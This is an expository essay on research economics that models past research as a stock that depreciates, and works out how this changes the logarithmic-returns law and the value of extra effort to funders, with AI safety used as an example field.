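# Research effort that goes out of date: depreciating knowledge stocks, logarithmic returns and what they imply for AI safety

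## Logarithmic returns and the stock of past research

Research usually has diminishing returns, meaning that the more work people have already put into a field, the less the next piece of work tends to add. A common way to model this is to assume logarithmic returns, where each doubling of total effort adds the same amount of progress. The assumption matters to anyone choosing between fields, such as a funder considering AI safety (research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm), because it implies that a newcomer achieves more where few people have worked before. Total effort normally means all the work ever done in the field, so a year of work from 1995 counts as much as a year of work from 2025.

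Economists who measure research spending instead treat past research as a kind of capital that goes out of date, and they write off part of it every year.

The difference matters most for a field with decades of half-forgotten work behind it. Suppose that 100 people have worked on a problem for 20 years, a total of 2,000 researcher-years, but much of the early work dealt with tools nobody uses any more, and few current researchers have read it. How crowded the field is should depend on how much of that work is still useful, because useless old work takes no opportunities away from a newcomer. A measure of total effort would count the field as crowded even if most of that work were now useless.

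### Where the law comes from

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a law of logarithmic returns for science in *Scientific Progress* (1978) and set out the argument again in *Epistemology* (2003). The resources of science have grown exponentially, while first-rate discoveries have arrived at a roughly constant pace. Rescher (2003) puts the growth in the number of American scientists at about 6 per cent a year for most of the twentieth century, and the growth of the world's scientific literature at about 5 per cent a year for two centuries. If input multiplies by the same factor every decade while output rises by the same amount, then output grows with the logarithm of input. In symbols, if cumulative effort C grows like e^(gt), then progress V = a log C, where a is a constant that sets the units, grows linearly, like agt.

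The evidence on research inputs is much firmer than the evidence on outputs. Scientists are easy to count, but deciding which discoveries are first-rate takes judgment. Rescher's indicators of output include the size of encyclopedias, academy memberships and Nobel Prizes. The Nobel statutes fix the number of prizes each year, so the total would grow linearly no matter what scientists discovered.

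Rescher also argues on theoretical grounds that a new item of information is significant in proportion to the percentage it adds to the existing information, and that adding up these percentage increases gives a logarithm. That is true, but it comes close to defining significance so that the law must hold.

Rescher used the law to forecast what happens once budgets stop growing. Cumulative effort then rises only in proportion to time, so knowledge rises with log t and the yearly gain shrinks as 1/t. After forty years, a field makes half as much progress per year as it did after twenty. The forecast assumes that the first year's work still counts in full in the fortieth. This assumption seems slightly at odds with the rest of the chapter, which describes the history of science as simple theories giving way to more complicated ones.

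Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), writing for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, derived logarithmic returns without relying on counts of great discoveries. He built his model before he came across Rescher's work. The model treats a field as a collection of separate problems, each with a difficulty (the work needed to solve it) and a benefit. It assumes that difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, so about as many problems take 100 researcher-years as take 10. It also assumes that benefits do not correlate with difficulty and that people solve the easier problems first.

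A hypothetical example shows why the value of research can grow with the logarithm of the effort spent. Suppose a field has ten problems that take 1 researcher-year each, ten that take 10, ten that take 100 and ten that take 1,000, all equally valuable. Researchers who start with the easiest will have solved ten problems after 10 researcher-years, twenty after 110, thirty after 1,110 and forty after 11,110. Each further ten solutions take about ten times as much work as all the earlier ones combined.

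The order in which researchers tackle problems affects returns less than one might expect. Cotton-Barratt argues that if researchers knew every problem's benefit and difficulty and always chose the one with the best ratio between them, returns would still be roughly logarithmic over a middle range. If they knew nothing and worked on every problem in parallel, returns would fall off somewhat more slowly. In a spreadsheet model with 100 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last, parallel work cut the value of extra effort by a factor of 1.4 between 1,000 and 2,000 units spent, whereas strictly logarithmic returns would have halved it. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. Cotton-Barratt suspects that even this departure from logarithmic returns is an artefact, because it arises from researchers crowding onto fewer and fewer unsolved problems, while real fields tend to open up new questions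 as they grow.

The assumption about benefits is less likely to hold. Cotton-Barratt grants that the simplest breakthroughs are sometimes the most valuable, and in those cases returns must diminish faster than logarithmically.

### How well the law holds

Cotton-Barratt cites as support American drug approvals, which have risen roughly in a straight line while spending on finding new drugs has risen exponentially, though it is unclear whether running out of easy targets is the whole reason. Computer chips fit too, if progress means the logarithm of how many transistors fit on a chip. That number has doubled about every two years, which is steady progress on a log scale. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a study of research productivity across several industries, found that each doubling had come to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

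Growth economists measure the same thing by dividing the growth rate of productivity by the growth rate of research input. If V is the logarithm of productivity, this ratio is the constant a. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the measure to AI research. Its derivation is exact only on a balanced growth path, where productivity grows at a constant rate, and off that path the measure is an approximation.

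Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than the logarithmic law predicts early in a field's life and lower late. In the invented case above, returns end after 11,110 researcher-years because there is nothing left to solve. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, provides some historical evidence about the early phase by comparing manpower with the number of first-rate contributors in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The logarithm fitted except in the early phases of the disciplines, where a square root did better. Under a square-root law, four times the effort gives twice the progress, so returns diminish much more slowly than under a logarithmic one. The ratio between investment and results also varied considerably from period to period, and a count of eminent people is at best a rough stand-in for a count of results.

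Heavy-tailed benefits are the other exception. If one discovery is worth far more than the next best, progress jumps when somebody makes it and doesn't follow a smooth curve. This may be common, since *Economic returns of research*, an essay on measuring the value of science, places research benefits among the natural and social processes in which extreme events dominate. Cotton-Barratt handles this case with a model of a single problem of unknown difficulty, in which the expected benefit is again roughly logarithmic in the resources spent. A funder deciding in advance can therefore still use the logarithmic law to estimate expected progress, even though the actual progress may well look nothing like it.

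Within the range where the law holds, the slope of V = a log C is a/C, so the next unit of effort is worth a/C. If past effort is ten times as large, the next unit is worth a tenth as much. The advice to favour neglected fields rests on this arithmetic, and the result depends on what is counted in C.

### Research as capital

The alternative to C comes from how statisticians measure buildings and machines. They rarely know what a country's capital is worth today, but they know what people spent on it each year, so they add up past purchases and subtract an allowance for ageing. This is called the perpetual inventory method, and an early example is Goldsmith's *A Perpetual Inventory of National Wealth* (1951).

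The economist Zvi Griliches did most to apply the idea to research and development. Griliches (1979), in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*, defined R&D capital as a weighted sum of past R&D spending. He acknowledged that this measures inputs. Unlike a used lorry, most research results have no market price, so the stock measures past spending, discounted for age, and does not directly measure what the research found.

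A single firm's knowledge depreciates because competitors bring out better products and the firm's secrets leak. A leak is no loss to society, so Griliches expected the social rate of depreciation to be lower than the private one. He still expected it to be above zero, because new products make knowledge about older ones redundant. In his example, a rival spends about half of what the original developer spent and produces an alternative that is 10 per cent better. If the original research counts as 100, total spending is now 150 but useful knowledge has risen only to 110, so the difference has to be written off as depreciation.

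The usual formula takes off a fixed share each year. Hall (2007), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, gives it in the form that Griliches and his co-authors used:

K(t) = (1 − δ) K(t − 1) + R(t)

This year's stock K is last year's stock, less a share δ, plus this year's research R. Most researchers set δ at 15 per cent, the figure Griliches had settled on; how good a figure that is for any particular field is a separate matter. In continuous time, with S for the surviving stock and I for effort per year, the same rule reads

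dS/dt = I − δS

The stock therefore shrinks whenever new effort is less than δS, even if effort is rising. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) presents a growth model whose knowledge stock loses 2 per cent per period. In the baseline run, research grows from the start, but the stock still falls for the first five periods.

Depreciation can also follow other rules. *Perpetual inventory method* (Dey-Chowdhury, 2008), a guide to how Britain's statistics office measures capital, describes both fixed-percentage and straight-line depreciation, which takes the same absolute amount off an asset every year until nothing is left. The percentage rule is more practical in one respect, because the loss depends only on the size of the whole stock and nobody needs to record how old each part is. The formula also simplifies the first few years by counting new research in full at once. In reality,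 research takes time to have any effect, and Griliches thought that the influence of a firm's R&D probably peaked three to five years after the spending.

Here is how 100 researcher-years of work depreciate at 15 per cent a year, calculated first with the loss applied once a year and then with it applied continuously.

| Years since the work | Left, yearly rule | Left, continuous rule |
|---|---|---|
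| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 85.0 | 86.1 |
| 2 | 72.3 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 61.4 | 63.8 |
| 4 | 52.2 | 54.9 |
| 5 | 44.4 | 47.2 |
| 6 | 37.7 | 40.7 |
| 7 | 32.1 | 35.0 |
| 8 | 27.2 | 30.1 |
| 9 | 23.2 | 25.9 |
| 10 | 19.7 | 22.3 |

Most of the loss comes early. Under the yearly rule, the work loses 15 units in its first year and about 3.5 in its tenth, and what remains never reaches zero.

Half-lives are often easier to understand than rates. Under the continuous rule, the half-life is ln 2 divided by δ, or roughly 70 divided by the rate in per cent. A rate of 15 per cent gives a half-life of 4.6 years, 5 per cent gives about 14 years, and 2 per cent gives about 35.

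### The running example

Return to the field with 100 researchers. Let it start from nothing, receive 100 researcher-years a year for 20 years, and depreciate continuously at δ = 0.15. Cumulative effort C is 2,000. The surviving stock is

S = (100 / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15 × 20)) ≈ 633

which is less than a third of C. (The yearly rule gives 641, and the difference is too small to matter.) The first decade of work makes up half of C, but only about 116 of the 633 researcher-years that survive. More than half of S comes from the last five years. For a real field the accounts rarely begin at zero, and somebody has to assume a starting value, as Griliches (1980), in *R&D and the Productivity Slowdown*, did by dividing the first year's R&D spending by its estimated growth rate.

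Replacing C with S changes the law to V = a log S. Economists already use a very similar relationship. In the equations that Griliches and Hall estimate, the logarithm of output rises in proportion to the logarithm of the R&D stock. Using V = a log S to choose between research fields is a further step that is missing from Cotton-Barratt's model, which has no depreciation.

The step brings a technical problem. Cumulative effort can never fall, but a surviving stock can, and the logarithm of a number close to zero is a very large negative number. If everyone left the field in the example, S would shrink by 15 per cent a year and a log S would drop by 0.15a every year without end, as though an abandoned subject could do unlimited harm. In an empty field the first hour of work would have infinite value. The remedy is to write

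V = a log(1 + S/S₀)

where S₀ is a constant amount of research. Progress is now zero when the stock is zero, and the next unit of surviving stock is worth a/(S₀ + S), which starts at a/S₀ and not at infinity. While S is well below S₀, returns are nearly proportional to effort. Once S is far above it, the formula behaves like the plain logarithm: with S₀ at 10 researcher-years, the marginal value in the running example is a/643 where the plain logarithm gives a/633. Hall uses an expression of the same shape for the stock-market value of firms, though for a different reason, namely that a firm's R&D capital adds to its ordinary capital.

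The evidence for logarithmic returns cannot show whether C or S belongs in the formula, at least where it comes from long periods of steady growth. When effort grows at a constant rate for long enough, cumulative effort and surviving stock both end up growing at that rate, so log C and log S follow parallel straight lines, and a steady flow of discoveries fits either. Hall similarly points out that, for firms whose R&D grows steadily, changing the depreciation rate only shifts the logarithm of the stock by a constant. Griliches ran into this problem when he tried rates from 0 to 30 per cent a year on American manufacturing data and could hardly distinguish between them. Rescher's two centuries of exponential growth are therefore equally compatible with research that goes out of date and research that lasts for ever.

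## Where the stock settles when effort is constant, growing or falling

Dividing dS/dt = I − δS by S gives the growth rate of the surviving stock, which is I/S − δ. Since V = a log S, progress per year is a times that rate:

dV/dt = a (I/S − δ)

Without depreciation, the same step gives a × I/C, which stays above zero as long as anyone is working, but with depreciation, yearly progress can be zero or negative even in an active field. The results below for constant, growing and falling effort follow arithmetically from the formula with depreciation, so they are only as reliable as its assumption that a fixed share of the stock goes out of date every year.

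### Constant effort

Suppose the number of researchers never changes. A young field has little old work to lose, so most of each year's effort adds to the stock. The yearly losses grow with the stock until they equal the effort going in, which happens at S = I/δ.

In the running example, the ceiling is 100/0.15, or about 667 researcher-years. At that size, 15 per cent of the stock, or 100 researcher-years, goes out of date each year, and the field's 100 researchers add just enough to replace it. Even if they all do good work, the stock is no larger than it was a year earlier.

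The gap between the stock and this ceiling halves every 4.6 years, the half-life of the stock, so after 20 years the stock is at 95 per cent of the ceiling. Another 20 years raises it from 633 to 665, which adds about 0.05a of progress. Without depreciation, the stock would equal cumulative effort, which doubles from 2,000 to 4,000 over the same period, and this would add 0.69a.

How much this matters depends heavily on δ. Here is the same field, still with 100 researchers, at other depreciation rates.

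| Depreciation rate | Ceiling I/δ | S after 20 years | S after 40 years | Progress from year 20 to year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2,000 | 4,000 | 0.69a |
| 2% | 5,000 | 1,648 | 2,753 | 0.51a |
| 5% | 2,000 | 1,264 | 1,729 | 0.31a |
| 15% | 667 | 633 | 665 | 0.05a |
| 30% | 333 | 333 | 333 | 0.002a |

The last column is a log(1 + e^(−20δ)). At 2 per cent, someone planning 20 years ahead could ignore depreciation without going badly wrong. At 15 per cent, ignoring it would lead them to expect about 14 times as much progress as the field will make.

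Rescher expected yearly progress on a fixed budget to halve between year 20 and year 40. With δ at 0.15, it would instead fall to about a twentieth of its year-20 level over the same period, and science would come close to a standstill within a working lifetime.

Hiring more people advances the field only for a while. If the field doubles to 200 researchers and stays there, the stock's ceiling also doubles, and progress eventually rises by 0.69a before levelling off again. More than half of that gain comes in the first five years.

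### Growing effort

Now let effort grow at a constant rate g. The stock ends up growing at the same rate, and its size follows from setting its growth, gS, equal to I − δS:

S = I/(g + δ)

A field that starts from nothing reaches this path gradually. Its stock at time t is I/(g + δ) multiplied by 1 − e^(−(g+δ)t).

Once the stock is growing at rate g, progress is ag a year, whatever the depreciation rate δ. Faster depreciation slows progress at first, but a smaller stock also loses less each year. The stock therefore shrinks relative to effort only until new work exceeds the losses by enough to keep it growing at g.

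What depreciation changes is the level. Without it, cumulative effort tends to I/g, so the surviving share is

S/C = g/(g + δ)

and progress is lower by a log((g + δ)/g), a gap that stays the same from year to year. One way to picture the gap is as a delay. Today's surviving stock is as large as cumulative effort was some number of years ago, and the last column of this table gives that number for δ = 0.15.

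| Growth of effort | C/S | Progress lost | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 6.0 | 1.79a | 60 |
| 5% a year | 4.0 | 1.39a | 28 |
| 10% a year | 2.5 | 0.92a | 9 |
| 25% a year | 1.6 | 0.47a | 2 |

In a field growing at 25 per cent a year, 71 per cent of all the work done so far is less than five years old. Most of it has had little time to go out of date, so C and S are fairly similar. When growth is 3 per cent a year, only 14 per cent of the work is that recent, and counting all past effort overstates the stock sixfold.

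These ratios describe fields that have grown at the same rate for a very long time. A field that started from nothing and has grown at 3 per cent a year has a C/S of 2.8 after 20 years and still only 5.0 after 60. A field growing at 25 per cent reaches its long-run ratio of 1.6 within 20 years.

Economists routinely use I/(g + δ) to set the opening value of an R&D stock when their records start partway through a firm's or industry's history. *Centrality in Production Networks and International Technology Diffusion* (2023), for example, divides each industry's first recorded R&D spending by its growth rate plus 0.15. Griliches's 1980 rule of dividing by the growth rate alone is the same formula with δ set to zero. Depreciation gradually removes any error in the opening value. At 15 per cent, only a twentieth of the error is left after 20 years, while with no depreciation all of it would stay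 in the stock permanently. Hall also argues against simply adding up past spending, because the total then depends too much on how many years of data exist for each firm.

Depreciation also leaves long-run growth unchanged in some richer models. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* models an economy in which existing knowledge can make new discoveries easier or harder, and research is paid for out of output that earlier research helped to raise. Long-run growth still depends only on population growth and on how strongly production and research respond to their inputs. The depreciation rate affects only the level of knowledge, through a similar g + δ in a denominator.

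The model has exceptions. In one special case, new knowledge is a fixed proportion μ of existing knowledge, so growth is μ − δ and depreciation reduces it one for one. And if existing knowledge makes discovery hard enough, the economy may never settle. A large stock then makes new ideas so scarce that they no longer replace the knowledge that goes out of date. The stock falls, discovery becomes easier again and the stock overshoots. The parameter values that produce the more complex cycles were chosen to stress-test the theory rather than estimated from data.

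### Replacement effort

Replacement effort is the part of each year's work that only offsets losses. It equals δS, so on the growth path its share of total effort is δ/(g + δ). With δ at 0.15, the share is 83 per cent in a field growing at 3 per cent a year, 75 per cent at 5 per cent, and 38 per cent at 25 per cent. In a field of constant size, the share rises towards 100 per cent.

This is an accounting share, and it doesn't divide researchers into two groups. A new method that makes an old one obsolete counts partly as replacement, even though its inventors thought of it as progress.

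The share also determines how much a field can cut its effort before its stock begins to shrink. A field that has been growing at 5 per cent a year can cut its effort by a quarter. The running example, after 20 years at constant size, can cut its effort by only 5 per cent.

Cuts of about that size happen. According to the OECD (2026), government R&D budgets fell by more than 5 per cent in real terms in 2025 across the nine countries that had reported by March 2026, and by 7.9 per cent in the United States. A permanent cut of 7.9 per cent would lower the stock in the running example from 633 to about 614 over the following years, a loss of 0.03a. The loss is small, but cumulative effort would keep rising even as the stock fell.

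### Falling effort

If effort shrinks by a constant percentage h each year, and h is smaller than δ, the stock eventually shrinks at the same rate and progress falls by ah a year. With effort down 5 per cent a year and δ at 0.15, the stock settles at ten times the current year's effort, compared with 6.7 times when effort is constant. The ratio is higher because the stock includes work from earlier years, when effort was greater. If h is larger than δ, the stock shrinks more slowly than effort, eventually falling at a rate of δ a year.

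When nothing depreciates, the stock keeps growing even as effort falls. If the number of researchers in the running example fell from 100 by 5 per cent a year after year 20, they would add at most 2,000 researcher-years to the 2,000 already done. Progress would slow but never reverse, and the field could gain at most another 0.69a.

When effort stops completely, progress falls by aδ a year, at least until the stock gets close to S₀. On the steady path, twenty years of growth at 5 per cent add 1.0a to progress. If δ is 0.15, a complete stop would undo that in less than seven years.

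Even a short interruption can set a field back for years. Suppose everybody in the running example leaves at year 20 and the same number of people come back two years later. By then the stock has dropped from 633 to 469, and it needs about another 12 years to return to 633 because it grows slowly near its ceiling. Cumulative effort, by contrast, stays flat for the two years and then resumes growing from the same level.

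This example assumes that work goes out of date at the same speed whether or not anyone is working in the field. If the losses came from the field's own new methods replacing old ones, a pause in research would also stop the losses.

### Why steady growth conceals depreciation

A field with constant staff or falling staff would therefore provide a test of whether research depreciates. Unfortunately, most of the evidence on research comes from periods of growth. For a firm whose yearly R&D spending R grows steadily, the formula for the growth path gives Hall's equation for the stock K:

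log K = log R − log(g + δ)

Economists use log K to estimate an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the R&D stock rises by 1 per cent. If V is the logarithm of output, this elasticity is the a in V = a log S. Their equations usually include a separate constant for each firm, to allow for lasting differences between firms. If a firm's g and δ hardly change, that constant absorbs all of log(g + δ). The estimated elasticity is then the same for any choice of δ, and it would be the same if the economist used yearly spending instead of the stock.

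This also holds in practice. Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009), in a survey also called *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, list six studies that tried depreciation rates between about 8 and 25 per cent and found little or no difference in the estimated effects of R&D. This suggests that the estimates are robust to the choice of rate, but it also means that they contain almost no information about δ.

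Firms' R&D spending varies too little from year to year to help much in estimating how long research keeps contributing. In Hall's data on American manufacturers, the logarithm of R&D has a correlation of 0.99 with its value a year earlier. Hall concludes that it is futile to put more than one measure of past R&D into the equation. This rules out the obvious method, which is to estimate separately how much work from one, five and ten years ago still contributes.

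Studies of whole technologies have the same difficulty. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of fitting a standard equation for technical progress:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is the level of technology, θ is a constant, β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ measures how well effort adds up when more people work at once. The equation has no depreciation. If λ is 1, A^β rises in proportion to cumulative effort C, so log A eventually follows (1/β) log C, which is the logarithmic law with a = 1/β.

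Under exponential growth, the usual ratio of output growth to input growth equals λ/β. But a field in which log A followed (1/β) log S would have the same ratio, so the ratio gives the right value of a but no information about δ.

Once growth stops, ignoring depreciation also gives a wrong estimate of a. Someone who ignored it would see cumulative effort double between years 20 and 40 of the running example while progress rose by 0.05a, and would conclude that returns to research had dropped to 7 per cent of their true value. They would think ideas had become much harder to find, when old ideas were going out of date.

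A sudden change in growth could in principle separate the two explanations. American R&D investment grew by 8.6 per cent in real terms in 2022, 4.1 per cent in 2023, 1.8 per cent in 2024 and 1.4 per cent in 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026). If a field's research effort had grown at 8 per cent a year for a very long time and its growth then slowed to 1.5 per cent, yearly progress ten years later would be 0.050a without depreciation and 0.024a with δ at 0.15. Total progress over the decade would be 0.62a without depreciation and 0.43a with it.

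That difference is large enough to see in clean data, but data on progress are rarely clean. For example, the efficiency of the chess program Stockfish, one of the series that Erdil and colleagues study, jumped in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks. A jump like that in the wrong year could easily hide the difference. Erdil and colleagues also report that it is often impossible to find a measure of research input that significantly improves on λ = 0, a model in which effort has no effect on progress. Where that is so, the data are also unlikely to show how fast the results of effort depreciate.

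δ may also not stay the same when growth changes. *Technological-Knowledge Dynamics in Lab-Equipment Models of Quality Ladders* derives the fixed-share rule from a growth model in which better versions of a product replace older ones. The depreciation rate in that model depends on the rest of the economy and is stable in the steady state. A slowdown would give economists a chance to measure δ, but it might also change δ.

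### Rates of return

The choice of δ has little effect on elasticities but a large effect on rates of return. The gross rate of return is the extra yearly output from one more dollar of R&D stock, and the net rate is the gross rate minus δ. The gross rate equals the elasticity times output divided by the stock, so if the stock is off by some factor, the gross rate is off by the same factor.

Suppose a firm's R&D grows at 5 per cent a year, and an economist who assumes 15 per cent depreciation finds a gross return of 30 per cent, or 15 per cent net. If the true rate of depreciation is 5 per cent, the stock is twice as large as the economist estimated, so the gross return is 15 per cent and the net return is 10 per cent.

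An older method avoids building a stock but has a more serious problem. It compares productivity growth with R&D spending as a share of sales, as if all spending were a net addition to knowledge. Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen point out that much of a firm's R&D only replaces knowledge that has depreciated. Only the share g/(g + δ) enlarges the stock, so the method understates the gross return by the same factor.

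Suppose a firm spends $40 million a year on R&D, its spending grows at 5 per cent a year, and δ is 15 per cent. Its knowledge stock at the start of the year is $200 million. Depreciation removes $30 million during the year, so the $40 million of spending enlarges the stock by only $10 million. If output rises by $3 million as a result, the gross return is 3/10, or 30 per cent. Dividing by all $40 million, as the older method does, gives 7.5 per cent.

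Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen put typical R&D growth at 3 to 10 per cent a year and conclude that, with δ at 15 per cent, the true gross return is 2.5 to 5 times the estimate. Their formula gives 2.5 to 6, since (3 + 15)/3 = 6. The 5 seems to be carried over from Hall's earlier paper, which gave the same multiples for growth of about 4 to 10 per cent. At 4 per cent, the multiple is 4.75.

Corrections in real data may be smaller than this. The survey cites work by Hall and Mairesse (1995) in which returns rose by about 5 to 7 per cent, presumably percentage points, when net R&D replaced gross R&D. A multiple of 2.5 would produce a 6-point rise only if the starting estimate were 4 per cent, and many of the survey's estimates are far higher. The formula treats every firm as growing steadily at the same rate, which may be why it suggests such large corrections. For whole economies, Hall, Mairesse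 and Mohnen think gross R&D may be an acceptable approximation. This makes sense if Griliches was right that social depreciation is slower than private depreciation. At 2 per cent depreciation and 5 per cent growth, the multiple is just 1.4.

The error is also smaller when the estimate is compared with the net return. The older method assumes that δ is zero, so it treats gross and net returns as equal. Not subtracting depreciation partly offsets the error from counting replacement as new knowledge. In the example, the estimate of 7.5 per cent is a quarter of the true gross return but half of the true net return, which is 15 per cent. If the true gross return were 20 per cent, the method would give 5 per cent, which equals the net return.

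## What one more unit of effort is worth

A rate of return describes what a dollar of existing stock earns in a year. A funder considering a new grant instead wants to know how much further one more researcher-year will take a field. The answer depends on when people need the results and whether the extra researcher stays after the first year. The formulas below again assume V = a log S and a constant depreciation rate.

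### A unit spent before a deadline

Suppose people need the research at a single date, the deadline T, so that only the stock at that date matters. Somebody adds one researcher-year of work τ years earlier. By the deadline, a share e^(−δτ) of that work is still useful. The slope of a log S is a/S, so the extra work adds

a e^(−δτ) / S(T)

If nothing went out of date, it would add a/C(T).

Depreciation therefore affects the value of new work in two opposite ways. Some of the new work is obsolete by the deadline, which makes it worth less. But much of the field's other work is obsolete by then too, so what remains of the new work adds to a smaller stock, and each surviving unit is worth more.

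The table shows which effect is larger in the running example if its 100 researchers keep working from year 20 until the deadline. It gives the value of one extra researcher-year at year 20, in thousandths of a, for deadlines at various distances.

| Years to deadline | Share surviving | S at deadline | C at deadline | Value with depreciation | Value without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
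| 0 | 100% | 633 | 2,000 | 1.58 | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 47% | 651 | 2,500 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 22% | 659 | 3,000 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 11% | 663 | 3,500 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 5% | 665 | 4,000 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.3 |

The two effects cancel when the deadline is about ten years away. At that point cumulative effort is 4.6 times the surviving stock, and just over a fifth of the new work survives. Someone who ignored depreciation would undervalue work done shortly before the deadline by a factor of three, and overvalue work done 20 years before it by about the same factor.

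In general the ratio is (C/S) e^(−δτ), which equals 1 when τ is ln(C/S)/δ. In a field that has grown at a steady rate g for a long time, C/S is (g + δ)/g, so the crossover comes

ln(1 + δ/g) / δ

years before the deadline. With δ at 0.15, that is 12 years if effort grows at 3 per cent a year, 9 years at 5 per cent and only 3 years at 25 per cent. A fast-growing field has little old work to lose, while the new work ages as quickly as it would anywhere else.

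*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) uses a formula with the same structure, in which an extra unit of work now is worth n/r. Here n is the relevance of that work, and r is the total relevance-weighted work that people will have done by the time they need a solution. Relevance is below 1 because people working far ahead of a problem have a poorer idea of what will help. If relevance falls by a constant percentage for each year further from the deadline, n is e^(−δτ) and r is S(T).

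Forgetting that r is also weighted by relevance makes an extra unit of early work look less valuable than it is. A funder might reasonably judge that only 22 per cent of today's work will be useful in ten years, and then divide by all 3,000 researcher-years that the field will have put in by then. This discounts the funder's own early work but counts everybody else's in full, so it values the extra unit at 0.07 thousandths of a instead of the correct 0.34.

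### Does faster depreciation make extra work more or less valuable?

Faster depreciation can raise or lower the value of extra effort, depending on what stays the same in the comparison. Suppose two long-established fields have 100 researchers each, and knowledge depreciates at 5 per cent a year in one and 15 per cent in the other. Their knowledge stocks have settled at 2,000 and 667. For a deadline two years away, an extra researcher-year is worth 0.45 thousandths of *a* in the slow field and 1.11 thousandths in the fast one, or about 2.5 times as much.

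Suppose instead that both fields have a surviving stock of 667. The slow field needs only 33 researchers to maintain that stock, while the fast one needs 100. An extra researcher-year is now worth more in the slow field, at 1.36 thousandths of *a*, than in the fast one, where it is still worth 1.11 thousandths.

These results are consistent because they hold different things fixed. If the stock is fixed, a higher δ can only lower the value of new work, by making it go out of date faster. If yearly effort is fixed, a higher δ also means that less of the earlier work is still useful. Which comparison a funder should make depends on what the funder knows. A funder who has counted the people in two fields knows about effort, and if the counts are the same, the field with faster depreciation is less crowded for an imminent deadline. A funder who has read both literatures and judged how much is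 still useful has estimated the stock, which already accounts for the loss of old work.

Even with effort fixed, faster depreciation raises the value of extra work only up to a point. A small rise in δ reduces how much of the new unit survives by a percentage proportional to τ, its age at the deadline. The same rise shrinks the stock by a percentage proportional to the average age of the surviving work. So a higher δ raises the value of extra work only if that work will be younger at the deadline than the average surviving unit.

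In a field of constant size whose knowledge stock has stopped changing, this average age is 1/δ, or 6.7 years at 15 per cent. In the running example with a deadline ten years away and no depreciation, the extra unit of effort at year 20 is worth 0.33 thousandths of *a*. Its value peaks at 0.40 thousandths when δ is about 7 per cent, then is back down to 0.34 at 15 per cent and 0.15 at 30 per cent.

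### Sustained additions

A grant can also pay for someone who stays. Each year of that person's work has its own age at the deadline, and adding up all the years gives

a (1 − e^(−δτ)) / (δ S(T))

for one extra researcher who starts τ years before the deadline and remains until then. In a field of constant size this tends to a/I, because the stock tends to I/δ and the two δs cancel. An extra person in a field of 100 is eventually worth about a/100, however fast the field's results go out of date.

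The same holds for larger additions. If yearly effort rises permanently by 10 per cent, the stock eventually rises by 10 per cent and progress rises by *a* log 1.1, or 0.095*a*. Without depreciation, cumulative effort would also end up 10 per cent higher than otherwise, so the eventual gain is the same. Depreciation changes how long the gain takes to arrive. Here is the gain in the running example if the field grows from 100 to 110 researchers at year 20.

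| Years since the rise | Gain with δ = 0.15 | Gain without depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.053a | 0.020a |
| 10 | 0.076a | 0.033a |
| 20 | 0.091a | 0.049a |
| 40 | 0.095a | 0.065a |

Half of the eventual gain arrives within about four years with depreciation, but takes 19 years without it. Without depreciation, the 2,000 researcher-years from before the rise always count in full, and the newcomers' work stays small by comparison.

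Depreciation makes the difference between one-off and sustained additions much larger. Ten extra people for 20 years amount to 200 researcher-years and give a gain of 0.091a at the deadline. Hiring 200 extra people for only the first year would give 0.016a, and hiring them for only the last year would give 0.246a. Without depreciation, all three plans would give 0.049a. A funder who knew the deadline and could hire any number of good people at short notice should therefore wait, but few funders meet either condition.

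A one-off grant may also have lasting effects on the size of a field. Cotton-Barratt considers an extreme case in which attention to a problem grows exponentially, in proportion to the work already done. Raising the total work so far by 1 per cent then makes the total 1 per cent higher at every later date. Under logarithmic returns the benefit is *a* log 1.01, or about 0.01*a*, whether the deadline is near or far. He thinks this growth assumption is probably unrealistic, and so is the opposite assumption that work today has no influence on later work.

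With depreciation, whether a grant attracts people who stay matters more than the grant's direct results, at least when the deadline is distant, because those people will still be producing new papers when the early ones are mostly obsolete. If a researcher-year at year 20 brings in one person who remains until year 40, the direct result is worth 0.07 thousandths of *a* and the newcomer's work about 9.5 thousandths, well over a hundred times as much. Without depreciation, the newcomer's work would be worth only 20 times as much as the original year.

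### Benefits that arrive every year

Many fields have no deadline. Research on crop diseases, for example, is useful each year from the time somebody applies it. Suppose a field produces benefits of a log S every year and a funder discounts future benefits at a rate r. After t years, e^(−δt) of an extra unit of work survives, and it is worth a e^(−δt)/S in that year. If the stock is constant, adding up all future years gives

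a / (S (r + δ))

Since the stock settles at I/δ, this equals

aδ / (I (r + δ))

With 100 researchers, δ at 0.15 and a discount rate of 5 per cent, one more researcher-year is worth 0.0075a. (Here a is an amount of benefit per year.)

For a given stock, a higher δ lowers the value of one more unit of effort, as the version of the formula with S shows. For a given yearly effort, a higher δ raises the value, because δ/(r + δ) grows with δ. But if r is zero, the value is a/I for any positive δ, because halving the useful life of research also doubles what each surviving unit is worth per year.

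The discount rate also determines whether research in a depreciating field is worth more or less than the no-depreciation formula gives. These are the values of an extra researcher-year at year 20 of the running example, assuming the 100 researchers keep working indefinitely.

| Discount rate | Value with δ = 0.15 | Value without depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0091a | 0.0105a |
| 5% | 0.0077a | 0.0060a |
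| 10% | 0.0062a | 0.0036a |

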